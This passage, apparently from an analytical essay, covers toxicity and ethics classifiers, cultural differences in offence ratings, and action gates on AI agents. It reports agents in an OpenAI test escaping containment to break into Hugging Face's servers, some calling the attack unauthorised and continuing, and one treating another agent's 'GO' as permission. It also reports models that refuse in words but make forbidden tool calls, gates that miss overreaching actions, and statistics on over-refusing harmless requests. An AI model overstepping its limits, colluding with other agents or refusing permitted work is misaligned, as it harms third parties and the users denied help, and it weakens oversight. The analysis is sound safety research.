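If two Brazilians differ by two points on care, the one with the higher score would rate a comment about 0.28 points more offensive on average. Even the largest possible difference, four points, would correspond to only 0.56, just over half a step on the rating scale. The real association may be somewhat stronger, because random errors in questionnaires and ratings tend to hide it.

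Davani and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that individuals' moral values matter far more than where they live. The 39.5% covers every lasting difference between participants, including how they use rating scales and how well they read English, and moral values account for an unknown part of it. The estimate for a country's average level of care was also larger than the one for individuals. The country estimate wasn't statistically significant, but with only 21 countries the study could easily have missed a real effect.

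### Other explanations for the link

Some people choose high numbers on whatever scale they are given. Psychologists call such habits response styles, and they can differ between countries as well as individuals. Someone with this habit would tend to score high on care and also rate comments as more offensive, even if the two were unrelated. Davani and colleagues removed participants who gave similar answers to every comment, but this would catch only extreme cases. Response style probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should have affected all six moral foundations similarly, and only two mediated the regional differences.

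A smaller study gives another reason to doubt that people differ only in their general sensitivity. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) had 57 students, activists and researchers in Europe rate YouTube comments about scandals involving six celebrities, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). The annotators first watched a news report about each scandal. The researchers grouped the annotators by their answers to an older moral foundations questionnaire, which produced groups of 41 and 16. The smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity.

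Both groups gave an average rating of 2.03, but they differed on particular comments. The smaller group rated comments about Ellen DeGeneres, whom staff had accused of bullying, as more offensive (2.27 against 2.05), and comments about the singer Lizzo, whom the news report linked to harassment, as less offensive (2.59 against 2.72). If the group had simply tended to choose higher or lower numbers, both ratings would have moved in the same direction. The differences are small and the smaller group had only 16 people, so chance may explain some of them. Still, moral values may affect which comments people object to without affecting how many they object to, and an overall average would not show this.

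English proficiency may also have affected the ratings, since every comment in Davani and colleagues' study was in English. Participants had to describe themselves as highly proficient, but someone can read a second language well and still misjudge how strong its insults are. Proficiency can't explain the regional pattern by itself, though. Australia and New Zealand had the same average as the Sinosphere, even though most people in the first region speak English as a first language and most people in the second don't. The proficiency requirement also affected who took part, and the researchers accept that their participants may not represent their countries.

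Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, averaging below 0.6, while the averages for Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were above 1.2. Over two thirds of the Chinese sample were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country. In the Sinosphere as a whole, people who scored higher on care tended to rate comments as *less* offensive, which the researchers attribute to the Chinese data. The regional differences and the mediation by care and purity both remained when they excluded the Chinese data.

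Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to have lower ratings, but this association was significant only when the 176 people in the Chinese sample were excluded.

Finally, the study is correlational. A strict religious upbringing could make someone both value purity and dislike swearing, without either causing the other. Participants also answered the moral questionnaire after rating the comments, so having just read an insult to their religion or sex could have affected how strongly they endorsed kindness or respect.

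### Is rating offence a moral judgement?

Before analysing the questionnaire, Davani and colleagues say they consider assessing offensiveness a matter of moral judgement. After finding the link with care and purity, they write that they have demonstrated that it is. But a rating can be linked to moral values without being a moral judgement. People who worry about germs may rate a restaurant kitchen as dirtier than others do, but they are still rating how dirty it is.

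A caring person may notice more quickly that a joke will hurt someone, and so rate it as more offensive, while thinking that the comedian did nothing wrong. To test for this, the researchers would have needed to ask whether it was wrong to post each comment and compare the answers with the offence ratings. The study gives good evidence that moral values have some connection with offence ratings, which counts against treating those ratings as morally neutral facts about a text. It does not estimate how often raters who call a comment offensive mean that posting it was wrong.

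### Errors by the model

Classifiers can introduce differences in scores that look like differences between cultures. Tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median Perspective score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. A researcher might attribute this gap to German speakers being ruder online or talking more bluntly, rather than to the classifier.

Nogara and colleagues tested this by translating 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English. The German versions typically scored 0.085 higher than the translations, while Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations. To check whether translation software had softened the German insults, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the results were similar. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German.

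More than a tenth of the German scores also fell on just a handful of values, matching to eight decimal places. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained this, and Nogara and colleagues suspect a fault in the model. A site that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations.

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that Perspective scored "Motherfucker, let it go!" at 0.97, but at only 0.10 when they replaced the first word with a Hindi insult of the same meaning. The Hindi word is common in English-language posts from India, so many readers there would understand the insult that Perspective missed. The model also scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17, although both only say where someone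 comes from.

These are errors by Perspective's own standard, since its scores should indicate how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. An Egyptian who finds a comment more offensive than an Australian does is not necessarily making an error. Telling model errors apart from differences in people's judgement requires asking people. Ghosh and colleagues first searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets with high scores. They then put the words into 33 template sentences to see how each word changed the score, and recruited 25 people per country to rate the words.

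Words like "muslim" and "feminist" tended to raise the model's toxicity score, but raters in India found them no more offensive as a group than words that barely affected it. This supports the view that the model was wrong about them. In Nigeria, raters found a similar group of words, including "feminist" and "maggot", more offensive than the researchers had expected. Without those ratings, the researchers could have mistaken a real difference in how offensive people find the words for another error by the model.

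Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective report its accuracy separately for every language. For a language as widespread as English, developers would also need to check accuracy in each country. A classifier could score very well on English overall and still miss most of the insults that people use in Lagos or Delhi.

### Three explanations of cultural difference

Even a classifier without such errors would have to deal with real differences in what people find offensive. Suppose someone posts the comment "Your grandmother was a witch" below a photograph of a woman who has died. An annotator in one country rates it extremely offensive, and an annotator in another doesn't find it offensive at all. They could disagree for at least three reasons.

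Annotators from two countries may use words differently. If "witch" means a bad-tempered old woman in one country and a person who kills by sorcery in the other, the annotators disagree about the meaning of a comment that calls someone's grandmother a witch. Both may still think it's fine to tease a family about a grumpy grandmother and wrong to call her a murderer.

Two raters may disagree about a comment because they have different beliefs about its consequences. Suppose both read the comment as an accusation of sorcery. One lives in a country where neighbours attack the families of suspected witches, and the other lives in a country where they expect everyone to laugh. Both may think it's wrong to put a family in danger. If each learned what would happen in the other's country, they could agree that the comment was wrong in the first country and harmless in the second.

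Finally, they may hold different moral principles. Suppose they agree about what the comment means and that no living person will be worse off because of it. One thinks the living owe respect to the dead, and the other thinks nobody can wrong a person who no longer exists. More information about the word or the neighbours won't resolve their disagreement.

Only the last case is strictly a moral disagreement, because the annotators reach different moral verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances. People can also disagree morally when they share principles but weigh them differently. For example, two people who value both free speech and kindness can disagree about a cruel joke because they rank those values differently.

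Turiel relied on the same distinction in his reply to Shweder about the eldest son's chicken dinner. If he was right, the Hindus who condemned the meal disagreed with most Americans about its consequences, but not necessarily about whether harming one's father is wrong.

The explanations can be hard to separate. People may disagree about whether damage to a family's honour is a bad consequence at all, which is partly a moral question. A convention can also rest on a moral principle, as when a society treats a word as unspeakable because it considers what the word names sacred.

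Davani and colleagues' results fit all three explanations. Participants may have understood the same English words differently. The link with care could mean that caring people expect comments to hurt more, which is a belief about consequences, or that they think hurting people is worse, which is a moral principle. The link with purity looks more like a difference of principle, but a person can find swearing disgusting without thinking it wrong.

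A follow-up study could ask annotators what a comment means, what they think will happen to the people it mentions, and whether it was wrong to post it. The researchers could then give everyone the same answers to the first two questions, for example by telling them that "witch" means a sorcerer and that the people mentioned will never see the comment. Any remaining disagreement about whether posting it was wrong would be much better evidence of different moral principles.

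### One system for many countries

Suppose a company removes a comment in any region where its average offence rating is at least 1. A comment that received each region's average rating would be removed in the Arab countries, where the average is 1.19, but stay up in the Sinosphere, where it is 0.80. Whether it is sensible to treat the regions differently depends on why their ratings differ.

If ratings differ between places because conventions about words differ, it is usually right to treat the places differently. The company could train its classifier on ratings from each place and keep up with local slang. It can still apply the same rule against insults everywhere, and so the same moral standard, while recognising that people insult one another with different words. It also needs to decide whose conventions apply when an Australian writes to an Egyptian. The reader's are a reasonable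 default for judging whether she will feel insulted, but the writer's matter more for judging whether he meant to insult her.

If people disagree about consequences, the company should try to find out who is right. Counting annotators' votes is a poor way to do this when they know little about what happens after a post. Accusations of witchcraft may need a strict rule where they lead to violence and no rule elsewhere, even if annotators in both places rate them the same. If most annotators wrongly believe that a harmless remark spreads disease, their ratings are no reason to remove it.

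If people hold different moral principles, better data can show where they disagree but can't determine which principles to follow. The company could follow the local majority, apply one standard worldwide or let users set their own filters, and each of these is a moral choice. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised people within it. For example, if most people in a country find it offensive for two men to mention their marriage, a filter that followed local ratings would stop them from doing so. Following the majority can therefore be unfair, even though it may seem the most respectful option, particularly to a moral relativist.

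A single worldwide score still matches some people's ratings more closely than others'. When Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the majority ratings in each region, the correlation was highest for Latin America and the Arab countries and lowest for Oceania and the Sinosphere. Perspective also agreed slightly more with individuals who scored high on care. The researchers suggest that developers may have recruited many annotators from poorer countries, but Jigsaw hasn't published who Perspective's annotators were. The correlation with North American ratings was also low, although the researchers assume that North American websites are the main users of Perspective's English model.

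## How a score becomes a decision to act or refuse

Whichever standard a company adopts, it has to decide what a high score should trigger. The choice matters more when mistakes are hard to undo. A site that wrongly hides a comment can restore it, and a chatbot that wrongly refuses a question usually wastes a few minutes of the user's time. An agent, which is a language model that can run commands, send messages or spend money, may delete a database before anyone checks what it is doing.

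### Three uses of a score

To filter comments, a site compares each new one's score with a threshold, then publishes the comment, hides it or holds it for a moderator.

A developer can run a guard model on the user's request and then on the chatbot's response, and show a refusal if either is labelled harmful. Developers can also train the chatbot to refuse by rewarding it for declining requests labelled harmful. There is then no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust.

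An action gate checks what an agent is about to do. The agent proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder, and the software running the agent holds the command while a classifier scores it. If the score is below the threshold, the software runs the command. Otherwise it blocks the command and either tells the agent to try something else or asks a person. Many current gates give a yes or no instead of a number, but their developers still choose how cautious to make them, which has much the same effect as moving a threshold.

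### Refusing harmless requests

A programmer who asks "How do I kill a child process?" wants to stop a program that another program started, but a chatbot that reacts to the wording may refuse to help. Researchers test for this with collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, whose prompts are harmless in context but use language that looks risky (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another language model marked each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share it marked as either kind of refusal.

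Current chatbots seem to handle these tests well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a large pool of prompts to six models and found the classic over-refusal collections "close to saturated". Audio models do much worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80%. The researchers picked requests likely to be refused, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. Every model refused less often when given a written description of the background, which suggests that missing context caused some of the mistakes.

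The wording of a refusal matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined responses from 16 models across 14 categories of harm and found the refusals "strongly morally evaluative". A programmer refused in that style would get no help and would also be scolded for a harmless request.

### Choosing the threshold

The reasoning that may explain why annotators hesitate to report a violation also gives a gate its threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed act is wrong, given everything the gate has to go on, *c* the cost of blocking a permissible act and *m* the cost of allowing a wrong one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the gate should block when the expected cost of blocking, (1 − *p*)*c*, is no more than the expected cost of allowing, *pm*. That is when

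*p* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *m*).

For example, if allowing a wrong act is nine times as bad as blocking a permissible one, the gate should block any act that is at least 10% likely to be wrong.

No single threshold suits every act, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Wrongly deleting a temporary file hardly matters, but a hospital should probably block a command that has even a 1% chance of wrongly deleting the only copy of its patients' records.

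When wrongly allowing something is much worse than wrongly blocking it, the best policy may be to block everything. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted or rejected patches, which are proposed changes to software. When accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one counted as equally bad, one version of the reviewer accepted 58% to 68% of the patches. When accepting a bad patch counted as ten times worse, every version rejected all of them. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/11, so a reviewer should accept a patch only if it is more than about 91% sure that the patch is good. If it can never be that sure, rejecting everything is the right decision, but the reviewer is then useless for this job.

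A gate can also ask a person. If asking costs *h* and the person always answers correctly, asking is the cheapest option when

*h*/*m* < *p* < 1 − *h*/*c*.

For example, if the penalty is 1 for asking, 10 for a mistaken block and 100 for a mistaken approval, the gate should ask whenever *p* is between 1% and 90%. That would produce so many questions that people would stop reading them carefully.

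### Why a toxicity score can't stand in for *p*

The formula works only if *p* is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the acts given a 90% probability of being wrong are wrong. On most sites, Perspective's scores aren't calibrated even for toxicity. Where 1% of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 can have only an 8% probability of being toxic.

Correcting that would still leave the probability of the wrong thing. If *t* is the calibrated probability that a comment is toxic, then

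*p* = *t* × P(wrong | toxic) + (1 − *t*) × P(wrong | not toxic),

where P(wrong | toxic) is the probability that posting a comment was wrong given that it is toxic. Suppose that a quarter of the toxic comments on this site are wrong to post, as are 2% of the others, and that these shares are the same at every score. The comment that scored 0.9 then has a *p* of 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 4%. An operator who considers the two mistakes equally bad should leave the comment up, because 4% is far below 50%. If he puts 0.9 into the formula instead, he will take it down. A polite blackmail letter would cause the opposite error, since its toxicity score could be close to 0 although sending it is almost certainly wrong.

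Developers can calibrate a toxicity score by checking what share of comments at each score readers find toxic. To calibrate it as a measure of moral wrongness, they would need moral judgements of a large sample of acts. If they had those judgements, they could train a classifier on them and wouldn't need the toxicity score.

### When most blocks are mistakes

If wrong acts are rare, even a fairly accurate gate will block more permissible acts than wrong ones. Suppose agents attempt 100,000 acts, of which 1% are wrong, and the gate blocks 90% of the wrong acts and 5% of the rest. It then blocks 900 wrong acts and 4,950 permissible ones.

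| | Wrong | Not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Allowed | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 blocks, 900, or about 15%, are correct. If 0.1% of the acts were wrong instead of 1%, fewer than 2% of the blocks would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct in the original example, the gate could flag only about 0.9% of permissible acts.

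The gate may still be worth having. It prevents 900 wrong acts but also blocks 4,950 permissible ones, so it reduces the total harm if allowing a wrong act is more than 5.5 times as bad as blocking a permissible one. The threshold formula gives the same ratio when *p* is 15.4%. But a positive result from this gate would be a very poor reason to accuse anyone of wrongdoing, since about 85% of the accusations would be false.

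### A conscience for text games

Researchers first tried using ethics classifiers to allow or block actions in text games, where mistakes hurt nobody. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' code. They marked events as good or bad, for the player or for others, and gave each a severity from 1 to 3. A "bad" label meant that an act was bad in some respect, which other considerations could outweigh.

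The agent they tested used one language model to suggest commands and a second network to estimate *Q*, the game points it could expect after each command. The researchers added a classifier trained on the everyday cases in ETHICS. It received the word "I" followed by the command, and returned a score *f* for how immoral the act was. The agent then chose between commands using

*Q*′ = *Q* − γ if *f* > τ, and *Q*′ = *Q* otherwise,

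where τ is the threshold and γ the penalty. They set γ to 10, which was large enough to effectively ban any command above the threshold.

| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent penalised in proportion to the raw score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Agent with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent using the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
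| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality is the total severity of the acts labelled bad for others. The thresholded classifier reduced it by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives a figure of 64%, which doesn't match its table. The raw score reduced immorality less and lost more progress. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise from an imperfect classifier, which got only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions right.

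These results are encouraging but limited. No agent completed even 4% of a game on average, so the study says little about agents that play well. The experts who finished the games did many things the students had labelled bad, and 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral by those labels. The classifier was also given only the command, so "I take the lamp" would get the same score whether or not the lamp belonged to someone else. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discouraged using their moral framework in deployed systems.

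A year later, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi to train the model that suggests commands, so that it would suggest fewer bad ones. Their agent behaved harmfully 25% less often than agents built with earlier methods. They also showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments from the games, each with the preceding 15 turns. The workers agreed with the students' labels of good or bad only 67% of the time, so even an agent that followed those labels perfectly would often have acted against the workers' judgement.

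Pan and colleagues released a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It has 134 text games with over 572,000 scenarios, and its labels record whether each choice involves seeking power, reducing others' well-being or breaking a moral rule, for example by lying or killing. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents trained and tested on ten of its 30 test games. In the table, violations are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100, and points are a percentage of the maximum.

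| Agent | Points | Moral violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 |
| Trained for points, then steered equally by classifiers | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Choices made by classifiers alone | 11.9 | 94.7 |

An agent trained only for points broke moral rules 62% more often than one that played at random. Pan and colleagues added an artificial conscience that penalises immoral choices during training, much as the one in Jiminy Cricket did. This removed most of the increase and lowered the agent's score by two points.

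Mujtaba and colleagues mix classifiers' preferences into each choice a trained agent makes, without retraining it. This works well against a single kind of violation. Agents steered entirely away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent with a conscience. The method did much less to reduce violations overall, and an agent that followed only the classifiers earned no more points than random play.

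The games also show a problem with judging acts one at a time. Avoiding killing tended to go with more deception, and Mujtaba and colleagues suggest this is because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. A gate that blocked every lie could therefore leave an agent with only worse options.

### Gates on working agents

Developers of commercial agents now use action gates on real computers, but these gates mostly check whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such gate in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. Fixed rules let the agent read files, and edit those inside the project, without any check. Most other actions, such as running shell commands, go to a classifier, which is also a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages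 and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action step by step, checking whether a rule forbids it, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The agent stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

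In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete branches from a shared server. The gate is designed to block this because the user might have meant only the copies on her own machine. Deleting branches isn't immoral, and the same command would have been fine if she had clearly asked to delete the branches on the server.

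| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. If one action in 1,000 overreached, a gate with these rates would block about 480 of every 100,000 actions, and only 83 of those blocks would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a mistaken block.

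Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the gate would become the default on several plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's main argument is that people are worse than the gate at reviewing the agent's requests for permission. Users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the gate caught 89%.

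These testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic also ran or commissioned all these tests of its own product. Still, the gap is very large and undermines the assumption that asking a person gives the right answer. If people approve nearly everything, asking them is little better than allowing the action. Apollo Research, a safety company that tested the gate for Anthropic, found that the gate missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

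The gate did worse in a test that used deliberately vague instructions. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't (19.8%). It blocked overreaching actions no more often than legitimate ones. Another Claude model, with some human checking, judged which actions overreached, which is hard to do when instructions are vague. The result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but it fits Anthropic's account of where the gate fails.

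OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews and that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. Neither figure is an error rate, because approving 99% of actions could be correct if 99% were acceptable. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the boundary, so it would not check a harmful action inside the sandbox.

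### Wording, policy, permission and wrongness

The classifiers in these systems answer very different questions, even when all of them end in "block" or "allow".

| Classifier | What it judges | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Wording | Would readers find this text toxic? |
| Llama Guard | Policy | Does this text fall in a listed category? |
| Claude Code's gate | Authorisation and policy | Did the user agree to this, and does a rule forbid it? |
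| Codex's reviewer | Permission to cross a boundary | Should this go ahead without asking the user? |
| Jiminy Cricket's conscience | Wrongness | Would people call this act immoral? |

A classifier built for one of these questions may be useless for another. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by keeping an action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while its authority to do so is active, but not after someone has withdrawn it. Qwen3Guard, which checks text against a fixed list of unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted actions but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is unsurprising, because a refund contains no unsafe content. Two models that received an authorisation policy, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 cases right.

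Safeguard did worse on 1,215 harder requests based on public examples from access-control software, wrongly denying 174 of the 767 permitted ones. Using it as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B prevented one mistaken approval but rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed. Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks involved no judgement. When they asked a smaller model to set out its findings in a particular format, it failed to give a usable decision in at least 117 of the 160 cases, and each failure blocked the action. Counting only the forbidden actions that this gate stopped would have made it look very cautious.

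Other gates too often flag harmless actions that look dangerous. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of its guard's false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for robots and found that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of harmless cases when it checked what the robot perceived, but 18.39% when it checked the robot's plans. The researchers suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, "pick up the knife" can look dangerous without the information that the robot is making a salad.

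Moving the threshold has limited benefit. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that, at settings at which a guard flagged no harmless actions, it missed 75.0% of unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5% with another. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), adding a reviewer that reasons about flagged actions modestly reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged, from 40.8% to 34.2%.

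Even a gate that perfectly detected unauthorised actions would allow some serious wrongs. If the landlord who won't rent to Black tenants told an agent to send his courteous refusal, the gate would allow it because the user had authorised it.

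## What a rule against acting on a positive label assumes

To stop the landlord's letter, a company could add a second classifier to the gate, one that predicts whether people would call an act wrong. It could then forbid the agent to do anything that gets a positive label. The argument for such a rule goes like this:

1. The classifier predicts that people would label this act harmful or unethical.
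2. Acts that people would label harmful or unethical are very likely to be wrong.
3. A system should not do what is very likely to be wrong.
4. Therefore, the system should not do this act.

People reason similarly about their own actions. A woman who learns that almost everyone she respects would condemn what she is about to do has a good reason to stop, even if she can't yet see what is wrong with it. The argument holds even if the labels are imperfect, because a high probability of wrongdoing is usually reason enough to hold back.

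Even with excellent labels, a rule that blocks every act with a positive label depends on seven further assumptions. The argument for this rule also doesn't cover negative labels, so it doesn't justify letting an agent do whatever the classifier fails to flag.

### The description contains what matters

A classifier labels a description of an act, so its label can't reflect anything the description omits. "He cut her open" could describe surgery, but it leaves out the patient's consent. A computer command can also leave out who authorised it, what it is for and what will happen next.

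OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident during a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet, but agents got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to look for solutions to the test. Breaking into the practice software was the agents' assignment, but attacking Hugging Face's servers was wrong because the company hadn't agreed to it, not because of any rude or obscene wording.

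The agents had information that a classifier reading only their commands would not have had. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, says independent investigators found that 688 agents took part. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their test but, with few exceptions, joined in anyway.

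Developers can respond by giving the classifier a fuller description, including the agent's task and who owns each system the agent accesses. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident. This result is encouraging but hard to judge without knowing how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

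A fuller description can also mislead. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A classifier that read the exchange would have to recognise that one agent can't authorise another to break into a company's servers.

The same act can also be described correctly in more than one way. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson in which one movement is moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Annotators would condemn only the last, so whoever writes the description can determine the label.

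### A judgement about a text transfers to an act

Many classifiers are trained on labelled texts, but a rule against acting on a positive label applies them to actions. A novelist can describe a poisoning without harming anyone, and an agent can empty someone's bank account by entering "yes" on a payment form.

Chatbots often fail to act on the judgements they express in text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, studied tool calls, which are instructions that a model sends to other software. All six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in words while making the forbidden tool call. They found 219 such cases even when the models' standing instructions stressed safety.

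In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests about finance, health care, education and law. They sent each request once as an ordinary chat message and again with tools available, such as one for changing a pupil's grade. They used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls. One kind of rule caught calls that left an approval field blank or filled it with a phrase like "skip_approval".

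Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools and ordinary prompting. Command R called a tool for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure isn't a sign of good judgement. Safety reminders reduced the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

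Some of this gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools also named the tool to use. The models were fairly small, so the most capable systems may do better. The experiment also tested models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier. Still, the experiment shows that good results on text are weak evidence about actions.

Training can sometimes close the gap. In a pilot study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with answers. For three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to tool calls without disrupting harmless ones. But two other models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. A more direct solution is to train the gate's classifier on labelled acts, including the details of each tool call, so that it doesn't rely on what it learned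 from text carrying over to acts.

### Not acting is safe

A woman's friend has eaten a peanut and is struggling to breathe. He carries an adrenaline injector, but she has never used one, so she asks a chatbot how. A guard that blocks specialised medical advice could block the answer, and the delay could kill him.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe a proposal that machines shouldn't act on their own where people disagree about the most ethical course. They reply that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, and that it means losing whatever good the machine could have done.

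Philosophers have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference doesn't matter in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

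Many philosophers reject his conclusion, since it seems worse to kill a stranger than to fail to donate money that would have saved one. Most of them still accept a duty to rescue someone when it is easy. Their view supports more caution about acting than about refusing, but it doesn't support treating every refusal as safe. In the threshold formula, giving mistaken refusals no weight sets the threshold to zero, so the gate blocks everything.

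The best reply for the chatbot's developer is that a refusal can include an instruction to call an ambulance immediately, and the operator can then talk the woman through the injection. That may well be safer than relying on a chatbot that sometimes gets medical facts wrong. It works less well if she has no signal or the operator doesn't speak her language. A developer that relies on this reply also has to write its refusals with emergencies in mind.

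In other cases, stopping is safe. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Giving up on those tasks would have hurt nobody. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. But an agent that stops halfway through moving patients' records to a new server could leave a hospital without them, so developers need to decide what counts as safe for each kind of task.

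### Wrongness can be judged one act at a time

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water. Normally, the robot should wait until the bridge is clear. But suppose another person is drowning, and the only route to her is across the occupied bridge.

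Annotators who judged each option separately could well call it wrong to push someone off a bridge and wrong to stand by while someone drowns. If a robot had to choose between the two, a rule that blocked every act with a positive label would block both, including doing nothing, so someone would still have to compare the options.

Defenders of the rule can say that dilemmas in which every option is harmful are rare. An agent that drafts emails or tidies files nearly always has a harmless alternative, even if it is only to ask the user, so the rule can usually block a bad option without taking the others into account.

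Another weakness of judging acts separately, more common in software, is that several steps can each look harmless but be wrong as part of a plan. At Hugging Face, some agents investigated weaknesses, others looked for credentials and others coordinated. The message board began with agents leaving notes in a system meant for software packages, and a classifier that judged one note at a time could easily have approved them all. Developers can reduce this problem by checking longer stretches of activity, but then the label no longer applies to a single act.

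### The annotators have standing to decide

Someone can be right about what a person ought to do without being entitled to make him do it. Philosophers call this entitlement "standing". For example, a neighbour who rightly thinks a man should visit his mother more often is still not entitled to lock him out of the pub until he goes.

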